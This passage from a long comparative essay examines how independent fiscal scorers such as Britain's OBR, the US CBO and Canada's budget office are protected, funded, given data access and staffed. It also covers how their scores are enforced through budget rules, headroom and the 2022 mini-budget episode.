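| Who can dismiss | Either chamber, without stated grounds | Chancellor, on listed grounds, with the committee's consent | Cabinet, for cause, if both chambers ask |
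| During a vacancy | Old director stays or deputy acts | Remaining members carry on | Cabinet may name an interim officer for six months; without one, publication stops |

Jacques had proposed a simple fix, giving the office rather than the officer the duty to answer parliamentarians. The OECD's review of the Canadian office, published days before his term ran out, recommended cross-party backing for interim appointments. It also recommended ending reappointment, because an incumbent might soften the analysis to win a second term (BNN Bloomberg, *OECD criticizes Ottawa over 'persistent delays' in appointing new budget officer*, 2026). The same objection applies to CBO's unlimited terms and, less strongly, to the OBR's single renewal.

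### Money and staff

The Treasury controls the OBR's budget, and the Treasury Committee has no veto over it. The Act allows the Treasury to pay the OBR whatever the Treasury "considers appropriate", subject to any conditions it chooses. Under a framework document (HM Treasury, 2011), the Treasury sets the amount in light of its overall spending priorities. The OBR recruits its own staff, who are civil servants, but the Treasury approves the total for their pay. The Treasury therefore determines how many people the OBR can afford to employ to check the Treasury's own costings.

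At his hearing, Haskel raised the risk that a government could undermine a seemingly independent office by denying it resources. Laura van Geest, who carried out the latest external review of the OBR, had observed the same risk and recommended a rolling budget covering several years. The OBR now has a version of this. Grady asked what Haskel would do if a Chancellor cut the money anyway. Haskel said he would talk to the Treasury first and, if that failed, tell the committee that the OBR could not do its job, which he called "the nuclear option". The MPs could then embarrass the Chancellor, but they have no power to restore the money.

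Part 2 of the same Act sets stricter protections for the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending and heads the National Audit Office. The auditor serves one term of ten years and can't be reappointed. The prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Commons Committee of Public Accounts to propose a candidate, and the auditor can be removed only at the request of both Houses. A parliamentary commission reviews the audit office's estimate, taking account of any advice from the Treasury, and puts it to the House of Commons, so the Treasury does not set the budget. For two years after leaving, the auditor may not work for the Crown or for bodies that the audit office examines, which prevents ministers from using the promise of such a job to influence the auditor.

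The OBR probably has weaker protection than an auditor because it works inside the budget process. Its framework document describes it as part of the "Treasury Group", and the Chancellor relies on its forecast to plan the budget, whereas an auditor examines spending afterwards. This role explains why the OBR is close to the Treasury, but it doesn't make the OBR's funding any safer.

CBO's director hires its staff, and Congress decides every year how much to give it. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $76.3 million for the 2027 financial year, 2 per cent more than the year before. Pay and benefits would take up 85 per cent of that, so a serious cut would mean fewer analysts. Ireland gives politicians less control over annual funding. Under its Fiscal Responsibility Act 2012, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, which assesses the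 government's forecasts, gets its money directly from the state's central account, up to a ceiling that rises with inflation. A minister who wanted to lower the ceiling would have to change the law in public.

### Methods, publication and forbidden subjects

British law gives the stronger protection to the scorer's methods. The OBR has "complete discretion" in how it performs its main duty, provided it acts objectively, transparently and impartially. The Treasury writes the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which sets out the fiscal rules and can guide the OBR on matters such as the timing of forecasts, but the Act does not let the Charter prescribe the OBR's methods. To change that guidance, the Treasury must publish a draft at least 28 days before it puts the new Charter to Parliament, and the House of Commons must approve the Charter. The OBR must itself publish its reports and lay them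 before Parliament, and ministers have no say over publication.

CBO has less freedom over its methods than the OBR. Besides its statute, it must follow directions in Congress's budget resolutions and each chamber's rules, which is how the House could require dynamic estimates in 2015. CBO is well protected from the president but much less protected from the legislators who ask for the scores. The OBR is more exposed to the executive, which funds it, although no one can dictate its methods.

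The law also restricts what the OBR can study. The OBR must take account of government policy, but it "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". If the Chancellor raises income tax, the OBR can publish what the rise will bring in, but it cannot compare that with a wealth tax or the opposition's plan. CBO can study alternatives and often does, but it follows the custom Rivlin started and does not recommend any of them.

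Several MPs would like the OBR to do more. John Glen, a Conservative and former Treasury minister, asked whether it should assess opposition parties' plans, as Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office does. Bell thought this would damage the OBR. He said a party might spend an election campaign calling the OBR liars and then have to form a government that relied on its forecasts. Haskel also opposed the idea, partly because the OBR lacks the staff and partly because civil servants would have to work with parties outside government.

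Their case is convincing for an office that writes the official forecast, because any new government has to work with that office from the first day. The drawback is that voters get the OBR's assessment of only one set of plans. As Bell acknowledged, the Dutch fiscal office estimates the cost of parties' programmes at elections and also produces the economic forecast behind the budget. One office can therefore do both, at least in a country where coalition governments are normal and most parties expect to share power at some point.

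### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted a set of principles for fiscal councils in 2014. There are 22, in nine areas, which the OECD's *Methodology for the Fiscal Advocacy Index* lists as local ownership, independence and non-partisanship, mandate, resources, relations with the legislature, access to information, transparency, communication and evaluation. The ones on independence take up the same safeguards as the national laws:

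- The government or legislature should choose leaders for merit and technical competence, without reference to party.
- The law should specify how long they serve, how many terms they can have, and the grounds and procedure for dismissing them. Ideally the term should not follow the electoral cycle.
- The leaders should be free to hire and dismiss staff.
- The budget should match the mandate, and a commitment over several years gives extra protection.
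- The office should stay out of making policy, so that nobody has grounds to think it partisan.

CBO's law falls short of the second of these in two ways, because it doesn't specify grounds for dismissing the director and it ties the director's term to the presidential calendar. The OBR does better there, but the Treasury's control over its pay and funding is hard to reconcile with the principles on staff and money. The principles also advise against copying a foreign model wholesale and call for domestic support from across the political spectrum. They are a recommendation, so a government that ignores them faces only criticism, as Canada's did in 2026.

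The European Union went further in 2024 with a directive that requires each member state to have an independent fiscal institution with a basis in national law. Each country must choose the institution's members through a transparent procedure, based on their experience and competence. The institution may not take instructions from the government and must have adequate and stable resources. The directive lets each country decide who appoints the members and who can dismiss them, and CBO, the OBR and the PBO differ most on these points.

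### Measuring independence

The *Comparative Independent Fiscal Institutions Dataset* quantifies such safeguards using legal texts. It codes 42 items for each of 41 institutions in 38 countries, including changes in the law up to 2018, and combines them into one index of political independence and another of expertise. The method is transparent, and anyone can repeat it because the statutes are public. It also allows comparisons over time, for instance before and after a reform.

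An index of legal independence may not show how well an office's independence holds up in practice. A coder would mark down the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) because one chamber can dismiss its director without giving a reason, and would credit Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO) with dismissal only for cause. Yet CBO has stayed open under acting directors for a total of about three years, while the Canadian office stopped publishing for seven weeks. The clause on vacancies made the difference, and an index can easily omit it because it looks like a minor administrative detail.

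The OECD's Fiscal Advocacy Index covers both law and practice. It rates 35 national institutions on their independence, analysis, communication and impact, and the impact rating depends partly on how often the media discuss an institution's work. An institution can therefore score high for influence despite a serious gap in its legal protection. Canada's office ranked first in 2024, and the OECD's review of the office reported both its influence and the gap, warning that the OECD could not take the office's resilience for granted.

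Another approach is to study what happens when the institutions' independence is under pressure. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2024), an OECD working paper, sorts the institutions into four types by their tasks and size, updates an older index of independence, and assesses how each type fares at "pinch point events". This tests the safeguards more directly, because a veto or a fixed term has no visible effect in a quiet year. However, there are few cases to study. The only OBR chair to leave early resigned, so his departure doesn't show how well the veto over dismissal would work against a Chancellor who wanted to dismiss the chair.

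## The data, staff and time that scoring takes

A scorer whom politicians cannot dismiss may still be unable to produce a score. Most of the facts it needs are in the files of the departments whose plans it is costing. Its staff have to get those facts, understand them and turn them into an estimate before legislators vote.

### Rights to government data

In Britain, section 9 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR a "right of access (at any reasonable time) to all Government information" that it reasonably needs for its main duty. This covers information held by ministers and government departments. The OBR can also require the people responsible for the information to explain it or help with it. This second right may matter more in practice, since a department's model can be of little use without help from the analyst who built it.

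The OBR's right of access does not override laws that restrict disclosure. According to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011), it excludes confidential information about taxpayers, which the Treasury also did without when it made the forecasts. The OBR therefore relies on HMRC's analysts for any work with individual tax records. The right also covers only information held by government, so the OBR cannot use the Act to demand figures from a bank or an oil company, even if they would improve a forecast.

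In the United States, the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires executive agencies to give CBO whatever its director considers necessary for its work. Until 2024 the Act made an exception for material that would be illegal to disclose. *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (CBO, 2021) describes other laws that give CBO access to particular records. CBO can use tax records for its long-term models of Social Security, the public pension system, and of Medicare, the health programme for older people. Certain CBO employees, acting as agents of the Joint Committee on Taxation, may also inspect tax returns without learning whose they are.

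CBO has no general power to demand data from companies either, but it can see some confidential company data that the government has already collected. For example, the agency that runs Medicare shares confidential figures with CBO on the rebates that drug manufacturers pay. CBO has to buy or negotiate for other private data. In *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, Swagel asked Congress for permission to accept data and services as gifts, and promised to disclose each gift and its source. This would save time and money, but it would let a company with a stake in a bill choose which data to give.

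### Delays and refusals

A legal right to data does not guarantee quick access. In 2021 CBO had more than 20 formal agreements with other agencies, typically specifying who may analyze a set of records and under what security. Each agreement takes CBO's staff 5 to 60 hours of work, but getting it signed takes anywhere from under a month to, in extreme cases, five years, nearly all of it spent waiting. CBO therefore uses restricted records more for long or recurring projects than for urgent ones.

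Some of the delays may be political. CBO reported that delays are more common when it wants an agency's information to estimate the cost of a policy the agency opposes. An agency can hold up an unwelcome score without refusing to provide the information.

Linked records, which combine data that two or more organizations hold on the same people, are especially informative and hard to get. To link a University of Michigan survey of older Americans to data from the agency that runs Medicare, CBO needs the agreement of the university, two federal agencies and a contractor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics turned down one project of this kind because it had promised its respondents strict confidentiality and worried about how the research would look.

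Another refusal weakened a report that CBO published in April 2023. Congress had asked about a rule that limits Medicaid payments to institutions for mental diseases, and CBO wanted records that would show which facilities the rule covered. According to House Budget Committee Democrats' *The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act*, the agency that held them refused, citing the exception in the 1974 Act and a change that Congress had made to a health law in 2000. CBO could not examine spending at those institutions. It relied on less detailed public data and on tables that the agency prepared, so it had to trust the agency's figures.

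Congress removed the exception the next year. The *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* (H.R. 7032, 2024) lets CBO obtain information from an agency with or without a written agreement, if CBO keeps it as confidential as the law requires the agency to. A later law can reduce this access only if it refers specifically to the provision. A second law that autumn authorised agencies to give CBO personal records that the Privacy Act protects.

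The new wording should help most where an agency is willing to share data but unsure whether the law allows it. The House Budget Committee's *H.R. 7032, The Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency had this doubt when it wanted to help CBO study its flood insurance programme. The Act does less about agencies that stall, because it sets no deadline for reaching data-sharing agreements, and one with the Social Security Administration had taken more than a year. When President Joe Biden (2024) signed the Act, he stated that agencies could still negotiate written agreements with CBO over what they disclose.

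The Act also did not restore data that CBO was losing at the time. For years the Department of Education gave CBO the incomes of students with federal grants and loans. In the summer of 2024 the department began to receive some of those incomes directly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. They then counted as tax information, which CBO had no legal authority to see for this purpose. In *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, Swagel (2026) was still asking Congress to amend the tax code, and warned that CBO's ability to analyse student aid would fall significantly from that spring. An administrative change in one department was enough to damage another office's model, even if nobody intended the damage.

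Sometimes nobody has compiled the figures needed to check an estimate. In 2022 CBO estimated that extra money for the IRS would bring in $7.1 billion through stricter enforcement by the end of fiscal year 2024. A congressman compared this with the $1.3 billion that the government later reported, and asked how CBO would avoid such serious errors in future. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that the $1.3 billion came from specific initiatives and that the IRS had not tracked all the revenue the extra money produced. CBO had already lowered its projections, partly because the IRS was slow to hire and train auditors. Without complete figures, neither CBO nor the congressman can tell how far off the original estimate was.

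A right of access to data also helps less when the people who collect the data leave. Heckman (2026) reported in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that job cuts had hit the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau hard. CBO regularly uses unemployment and price figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and household surveys from the Census Bureau.

### Guarding confidential records

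The law requires CBO to keep data as confidential as the agency that supplied it does, and CBO employees face the same penalties for leaks as that agency's employees. Depending on the agreement, an analyst may have to lock the office, fit a privacy screen to the monitor, keep paper copies in a safe, or use a separate computer that never connects to the internet. The Census Bureau and the Department of Education also review CBO's results before it can publish them, in case a figure reveals something about an individual.

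When CBO's analysts log in to another agency's computers, CBO has to make sure that their work does not reveal a committee's proposal. Staff at the agency might otherwise work out from the analysis what the committee is planning.

In November 2025, the same month that outsiders got early access to the OBR's Budget report, CBO confirmed that someone had hacked its systems. The chairman of the House Budget Committee blamed a "complex foreign actor", according to The Record's *Congressional Budget Office implementing new security controls following cyberattack*. Swagel told Congress in March 2026 that the hackers had accessed a subset of CBO's emails.

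Emails can be as sensitive as tax records. Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025) noted that CBO's network holds private communications with lawmakers and their staff about legislation, some of it on national security. The safes and offline computers protect other agencies' data, but committees often email their questions about unfinished bills. If they stop trusting email, they may ask fewer questions while a bill is still easy to change.

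The Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* (2025) connected the breach with the previous year's law. The foundation, which campaigns for the use of open data in policy, had recently praised CBO's openness about how it handles data. It now wanted an independent assessment of CBO's security and a requirement that Congress periodically renew CBO's wider powers of access. Periodic renewal would let Congress check the safeguards regularly, but it would also give CBO's opponents repeated chances to cut off its data.

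CBO expected to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in the 2026 financial year, almost a tenth of its funding. That money would employ about 30 people at CBO's average cost for pay and benefits. Congress provided an extra $2.75 million, but the rest of the budget stayed flat while pay rose. CBO therefore planned to shrink from 274 positions in March 2026 to about 268.

### Staff and output

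CBO is smaller than the other bodies that advise Congress, with less than half as many staff as the Congressional Research Service and less than a tenth as many as the Government Accountability Office. Some of its analysts specialise in a subject such as defence or energy, and others in building simulation models. Assistant analysts move between subjects when demand surges, and outside consultants help with health care, farm programmes and economic forecasting. Since 2023 the staff have used commercial AI tools to write code and summarise draft bills.

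| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $70.0 million | $74.75 million | $76.3 million |
| Staff | about 270 | about 268 | 285 |
| Estimates for bills that create or change programmes | 779 | 900 expected | 900 expected |
| Estimates for bills that provide annual funding | 196 | 150 expected | 150 expected |

CBO's 975 estimates in 2025 come to 3.6 per employee. The number per analyst must be higher, because many employees do other work. If half of the staff scored bills, each of them produced about seven. Dividing CBO's entire budget by the number of estimates gives about $72,000 each, but the actual average cost was lower, because the budget also paid for the baseline and about a hundred reports and other publications. These averages combine the two-page estimate for the AI terrorism bill with the scores of vast tax and spending packages.

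CBO also answers thousands of informal requests, but it gives no exact figure. For one bill, the annual defence authorisation act, it analysed 2,809 amendments from 419 members of Congress, more than three-quarters of the membership (CBO, 2026).

CBO has asked for 285 employees two years running. It requested $75.8 million for 2026 to hire 15 more people, nine of them to work on subjects such as health care, border security, student loans and the wider economic effects of policy. Congress gave it $74.75 million, including extra money for security. Excluding the security money, CBO got $3.8 million less than it had requested. Its 2027 request would add 17 people to the reduced staff, six of them in posts that CBO had been unable to refill after people left. The new posts include four for analysing defence and welfare programmes and three for cybersecurity and other computer work.

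### Who waits for a score

The 1974 Act also sets the order in which CBO serves Congress, starting with the two Budget Committees. It gives priority as well to the Appropriations Committees, which decide annual funding, and to the House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees, which write tax law. CBO works closely with party leaders and helps individual members as time allows. CBO says that meeting all of the individual members' needs would take a significantly larger budget.

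On 31 December 2025, CBO was preparing 270 cost estimates, nearly all for bills that a committee had approved (CBO, 2026). By the autumn of 2026 the queue had reached 395 bills, 40 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026). It had grown even though CBO completed more estimates in the third quarter than in the second. Some bills had been waiting since at least March. At its 2025 rate for such bills, CBO would need six months to complete 395 estimates.

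The queue probably does less harm than its length suggests, because CBO finishes almost every estimate before the full House or Senate votes on the bill. Many of the waiting bills may never get a vote. Still, a sponsor without a score has a harder time answering colleagues who suspect the bill is expensive. Congress has also made the queue harder to manage by increasingly asking for estimates of bills that are heading for a vote but that no committee has worked through, which gives CBO less warning.

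Other questions get a partial answer or none. After a hearing in November 2025, one member asked what it costs the government to subsidise people who have health insurance but never use it. CBO judged that such people probably increase the deficit, but it had not estimated by how much. Another member asked whether CBO's projections of drug development include new uses that researchers find for approved drugs. They do not, because CBO has lacked the resources. CBO also gives a single figure for a bill's cost partly because calculating a range would substantially delay the estimate.

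### The 2025 reconciliation act

In 2025 Congress passed a large package of tax and spending changes under reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for budget bills. CBO answered thousands of requests while committees drafted the package, and its staff met with members to take questions during the House debate.

One section withdrew tax credits for health insurance from several groups of immigrants, including refugees and people with asylum. CBO used government records to count the people in those groups and adjusted the total to fit its own population projections. It then estimated how many of them would have qualified on income and other grounds, and what share would have signed up. CBO concluded that the section would reduce enrolment through the public insurance marketplaces by an average of 800,000 people a year over ten years. It scored the section as saving almost $70 billion.

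A congressman later asked for the number of people affected in each immigration category. CBO had not calculated those numbers. Some people belong to more than one category, and the score required only the total. An office in a hurry can reasonably stop there, though this leaves critics less to check.

The analysts also had to set a cutoff date for new information. For the population count, they included court and administration decisions up to 10 April 2025, and they kept that date for every later version of the legislation. Updating it might have made later estimates more accurate, but members comparing two versions could not have told whether the score changed because of the bill or because of newer decisions.

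CBO provided estimates before the votes, but some of the work took longer. The House passed its version of the bill in May, and CBO published a dynamic estimate of that version on 17 June, before the bill became law on 4 July. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025), which covers the final act, is dated 21 July.

### Borrowing analysts and buying estimates

Departments draft the costings, so the OBR needs less staff time of its own, and its budget does not include most of the work. The right to explanations in section 9 supports this arrangement because departments cannot give the OBR a figure and then refuse to discuss it.

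Relying on departments' analysts makes the OBR somewhat less independent, because the analysts who run the models have managers who answer to the ministers behind the measure. If a department is short of staff or reluctant to try a different method, the OBR may have nobody on its own staff who can produce a better costing in time.

Another response to the shortage of analysts is to pay outsiders. H.R. 2524, a bill in Congress, would let committees buy private estimates. A committee low in CBO's order of priority could then get a figure without waiting for CBO, and a second estimate might reveal a weak assumption in the first. Some outsiders clearly have the skill. For example, the Budget Lab at Yale University built its own model from the code CBO released for its model of taxes on capital.

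But private estimators would have trouble getting the data. CBO says outsiders often cannot fully reproduce its results because the law bars them from seeing the underlying records. Private estimates would also be hard to compare with CBO's unless they used the same baseline and economic forecast. For tax bills, the law requires even CBO to use the Joint Committee on Taxation's figures, so a private estimate would have no official standing unless Congress also changed that law.

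The more serious problem is that the committee would be the customer. A committee that wants its bill to pass could commission several estimates and publish the lowest, and a firm hoping for more work would know which answer the committee wanted. Hiring consultants, as CBO does, carries less of this risk because CBO chooses them and remains responsible for the estimate.

Two congressmen asked CBO about an AI platform, trained on its data and models, that would give congressional offices quick informal estimates. CBO had not considered building one. It replied that it would need engineers it does not have, money to maintain the system, and safeguards to keep the system's answers from revealing confidential data.

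The National Taxpayers Union wants Congress to give CBO enough resources to keep up with its workload. It also blames Congress for adding to the strain by passing annual funding late and bundling legislation into enormous bills. More analysts would cost little compared with most of what they score. CBO estimated that the 11 new posts in its 2027 request would cost $800,000 that year, or about 1 per cent of its budget. Most of the new staff would work only part of that year.

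## What gives a score its force

In March 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated that the British government's planned welfare cuts would save less than ministers had thought. The OBR could not block the plan or order bigger cuts. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, still enlarged the cuts shortly before her Spring Statement, according to the Diss Express, a local newspaper.

Scores get their force from the people and institutions that use them. Congress has written them into its procedures. British Chancellors promise to obey fiscal rules, and the OBR judges whether they are on course. Governments in the European Union have to answer their fiscal councils in public. Lenders, journalists and voters may also believe the scorer rather than the minister, which can hurt a government more than any rule.

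### Points of order

The 1974 Act that created CBO gave Congress few limits to enforce. Joyce points out that it did not set a particular size for the budget or impose a rule such as a balanced-budget requirement. Congress added deficit targets backed by automatic cuts in 1985, and caps on annually approved spending in 1990.

Each spring Congress is supposed to adopt a budget resolution, which sets totals for spending and revenue. The Budget Committees divide the spending total into allocations for the other committees. Suppose a committee has used up its allocation and then proposes a bill that would add $12 billion to spending. Any member can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill breaks the budget rules. The presiding officer relies on the Budget Committee's estimate of the cost and upholds the objection if the bill is over the limit. The chamber must then stop considering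 the bill unless it votes to waive the rule.

A budget rule is enforced only if a member objects to a bill that breaks it. In the House, a simple majority can waive the rule, and usually waives it in advance when setting the terms of debate. In the Senate, most budget waivers need 60 of the 100 votes. Most Senate bills already need 60 votes to end debate, so the waiver requirement matters most for amendments and reconciliation bills.

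Congress enforces its budget rules using the Budget Committees' estimates, which can differ from those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). CBO describes the committees as Congress's scorekeepers and says its own estimates "can—but need not—be used" to enforce the rules. The committees normally adopt CBO's figures, but in 2025 the Senate committee's chairman chose a baseline that made extending expiring tax cuts appear to cost almost nothing.

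A score also has force only if there is a limit for the bill to break. Joyce notes that in many years Congress adopts no budget resolution, or only the House does. The chambers then have to improvise limits or manage without them.

### Pay-as-you-go cuts

Pay-as-you-go rules require Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits with savings or revenue elsewhere. Congress first passed such a law in 1990, let it lapse in 2002 and passed a new version in 2010.

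Under the 2010 law, the White House budget office keeps two running scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten. If a new law adds $50 billion to the deficit over ten years, the office enters a cost of $5 billion for each year on the ten-year scorecard. It uses the Budget Committees' estimate if the new law refers to it, and otherwise makes its own. At the end of each annual session of Congress, the office adds up the entries. If they show a net cost for the year, the president must order cuts of that size across a list of benefit programmes. Social Security is exempt, and the cut to Medicare cannot exceed 4 per cent.

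In the law's first fifteen years, Congress never let these cuts happen. It exempted expensive laws, postponed the cuts or reset the scorecard to zero, often in a clause of a large spending bill that few voters would notice. The threat still gives the minority party some leverage, because its senators can usually demand something in return for the votes needed to cancel the cuts.

### Reconciliation limits

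Reconciliation was a minor part of the 1974 Act, meant for adjusting spending bills late in the year. Joyce credits David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, with moving it to the spring, which gave Congress time to rewrite whole programmes. The process begins with a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the deficit by set amounts. The committees draft their parts, and the Budget Committee combines them into one bill. Senate rules limit debate on that bill, so opponents cannot filibuster it and 51 votes are enough to pass it.

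In return, each provision has to be about the budget. The Byrd rule, which Senator Robert Byrd proposed in 1985, lets any senator object to "extraneous" provisions. These include changes to Social Security, provisions with no budgetary effect, and those whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to their purpose. A committee's provisions are also extraneous if they increase the deficit beyond the budget window without offsetting savings, so CBO's cost estimates include information about later decades. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on each objection. If the presiding officer upholds it, only that provision is removed from the bill, unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

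A provision with a large score can still be dropped from a reconciliation bill. In 2021 Democrats tried to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour through reconciliation. CBO estimated that the increase would add $54 billion to the deficit over ten years, and supporters took this as proof that it was a budget measure. The Senate parliamentarian advised that the budgetary effect was incidental, and the increase came out of the bill.

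### Headroom

In Britain, where procedure has no equivalent of a point of order, a score gets its force from headroom, the margin by which the OBR's forecast meets a fiscal rule. In October 2026 the headroom against the main rule was £15 billion.

That was £7 billion less than at the Budget of November 2025. The OBR breaks down the change:

| | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Headroom in November 2025 | 22 |
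| Forecast changes up to March 2026 | +8 |
| New policies up to March 2026 | −6 |
| Forecast changes since March | −11 |
| Policies in the October Budget | +2 |
| Headroom in October 2026 | 15 |

Changes to the forecast moved the total more than the policies did, first up and then down. A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would add about £16 billion to borrowing, enough to wipe out the headroom. A Chancellor who wanted to keep the rule would then have to raise taxes or cut spending, even if no policy had changed.

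The margin is small compared with the usual forecast errors. Since the pandemic, the OBR has revised its forecast of borrowing three years ahead by an average of £18 billion at each forecast, before counting new policies. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56 per cent. Raising that to 60 per cent would require headroom of about £25 billion, and raising it to 70 per cent would require about £50 billion. Chancellors since 2010 have kept headroom of close to £30 billion on average.

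Reeves had only £9.9 billion of headroom after her first Budget in October 2024. City AM's *OBR chair* reported that when the forecast worsened, she made £14 billion of cuts to meet her rules. These included the enlarged welfare cuts and restored the headroom to exactly £9.9 billion. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, denied that the forecast had forced her decision, since a smaller margin would also have met the rule. "They could have settled for five," he told MPs. After a revolt by Labour MPs, the government dropped most of the welfare proposals.

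The November 2025 Budget followed a similar course. The OBR lowered its forecast of productivity growth, but its last forecast before Reeves's new measures still showed her meeting the rule by about £4 billion. She raised taxes by £26 billion a year by 2029–30, partly to pay for extra welfare spending and partly to build a bigger margin. In a Commons debate the next week, which Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025) reproduces, a Treasury minister defended the new margin of £21.7 billion as critical to reducing the cost of borrowing.

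The government has since reduced how often a forecast can cause this kind of scramble. The Finance Act 2026 requires the OBR to assess the main fiscal rule once a year, according to the OBR's page on its legal duties. The OBR still publishes a spring forecast, but a bad one no longer comes with an official assessment that the Chancellor has to respond to within weeks.

A rule has little force if the Chancellor doesn't mind breaking it. Britain also has a cap on welfare spending, and the October 2026 forecast shows the government on course to exceed it by almost £3 billion in 2029–30, even after allowing for the permitted margin. The same office assessed the cap and the main rule using the same forecast, but the formal test of the cap comes only after the next election, and governments have frequently raised the cap since 2014. The main rule has much more influence because Chancellors have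 staked their reputations on it.

### Comply or explain

The EU's 2024 directive on national budgets gives governments two months to comply with their fiscal council's assessment or explain publicly why they will not. If a council says that a budget will break the national spending limit, for example, the finance ministry can change the budget or publish its reasons for disagreeing or for going ahead anyway.

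Such a rule leaves the decision with elected ministers but prevents them from ignoring an awkward report until journalists lose interest. It is weaker than a Senate point of order because the government judges whether its own explanation is good enough, so a minister can meet the deadline with a few bland paragraphs. The rule works best where an opposition party or a newspaper will read the explanation and quote it back to the government.

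### The 2022 mini-budget

Liz Truss became British prime minister on 6 September 2022, promising tax cuts. That day the OBR sent her Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, a draft forecast and offered to update it in time for his first announcement, but he declined. The law did not require a forecast, because the government did not treat the announcement as a formal Budget.

On 23 September Kwarteng announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27. He cancelled a planned rise in company tax, reversed an increase in National Insurance (a tax on earnings), brought forward a cut in the basic rate of income tax and abolished the top rate. He announced no savings to pay for the cuts. The government had also just promised to hold down energy bills, at an expected cost of £60 billion for the first six months. Nobody outside government had an official estimate of how these measures would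 affect the debt.

Investors sold the pound and British government bonds, known as gilts. When a bond's price falls, its yield rises and the government pays more to borrow. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8 per cent the day before the announcement to more than 5 per cent on 28 September. The pound briefly fell to about $1.03, a record low.

Pension funds made the fall in gilt prices worse. Many had used borrowed money to invest in gilts, and as prices fell their lenders demanded more security. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to new demands. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank eventually bought £19.3 billion.

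Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed almost all the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. The OBR finally published a forecast on 17 November, under a new prime minister.

It is hard to say how much the missing forecast contributed to this. Interest rates were rising around the world, and the day before the announcement the Bank of England had confirmed plans to sell some of its gilts. Bank researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling by pension funds. Investors might also have sold gilts if they had seen an OBR forecast showing debt rising every year. The forecast could have helped more before the announcement, since ministers who knew they had to publish it might have cut taxes less or found savings.

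Curtice and colleagues nevertheless think the episode strongly supports the case for independent forecasts. They also cite international studies that found that effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent council, reduce a government's borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. At British debt levels, that would save £37–55 billion a year. The estimate covers the rules and council together, so it doesn't isolate the council's effect, and lenders may already have trusted the governments that adopted both.

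Ministers also use the OBR's reputation to support their own claims. In November 2025, government sources told Bloomberg that an improved forecast had let the government drop a plan to break a manifesto promise on tax. The OBR then released a letter showing that its forecasts had not changed dramatically after 31 October. In City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*, David Miles of the OBR says it released the letter to "set the record straight". The government could brief reporters about the forecast, but it could not control whether the OBR contradicted it.

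### The Budget Responsibility Act 2024

Labour won the 2024 election promising that no government would repeat the mini-budget, and passed the Budget Responsibility Act within months. Before ministers announce a fiscally significant package to Parliament, the Treasury must ask the OBR to assess it. A package is significant if it costs at least 1 per cent of national output in any year, or about £32 billion on the OBR's forecast for 2026–27. If ministers go ahead without an assessment, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce one as soon as it can. Temporary emergency measures are exempt, because a government facing a pandemic may not have time to wait.

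Kwarteng's tax cuts would have been well over the threshold. The Act sets no limit on a package's cost and would not have stopped him from announcing the cuts, but he could not have kept the OBR from assessing them. A later Parliament could repeal the Act by a simple majority, but it would have to do so openly, and lenders would remember what happened in 2022.

### Are the forecasters too powerful?

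Critics object that unelected economists now decide what elected governments can afford. Davies (2026) makes a version of this argument about the system's design in *headroom on the headroom*, arguing that the gap between a forecast and a target is bound to swing at random, so every six months the Chancellor appears to have found either a "war chest" or a "black hole". Day-to-day spending is hard to cut quickly, so most of the adjustment falls on investment, which suffers badly from stopping and starting.

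The usual reply to people who blame the OBR is that politicians write the rules. Curtice and colleagues compare blaming the OBR to blaming referees for the poor state of football. The Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) finds that calls for reform often come from people who want more room to spend. Chancellors can also change the rules whenever they like, according to a witness at a House of Lords inquiry summarised in Care England's *The UKs fiscal framework* (2025). They have done so often enough that Hughes, in City AM's *Made to be broken?*, says his heart sinks at each new discussion of the subject.

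This reply is right about where the authority comes from, but it understates how much the forecasters' judgement matters once a rule is in place. In November 2025 the OBR calculated that borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030–31 if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than it expected, and about £40 billion higher if productivity grew that much slower. Both figures are more than twice the current headroom. Three people have to choose one central forecast from that range, and if they reasonably change their minds, the government can go from meeting a rule to breaking it. A Chancellor could change the rule instead, but that might raise government borrowing costs.

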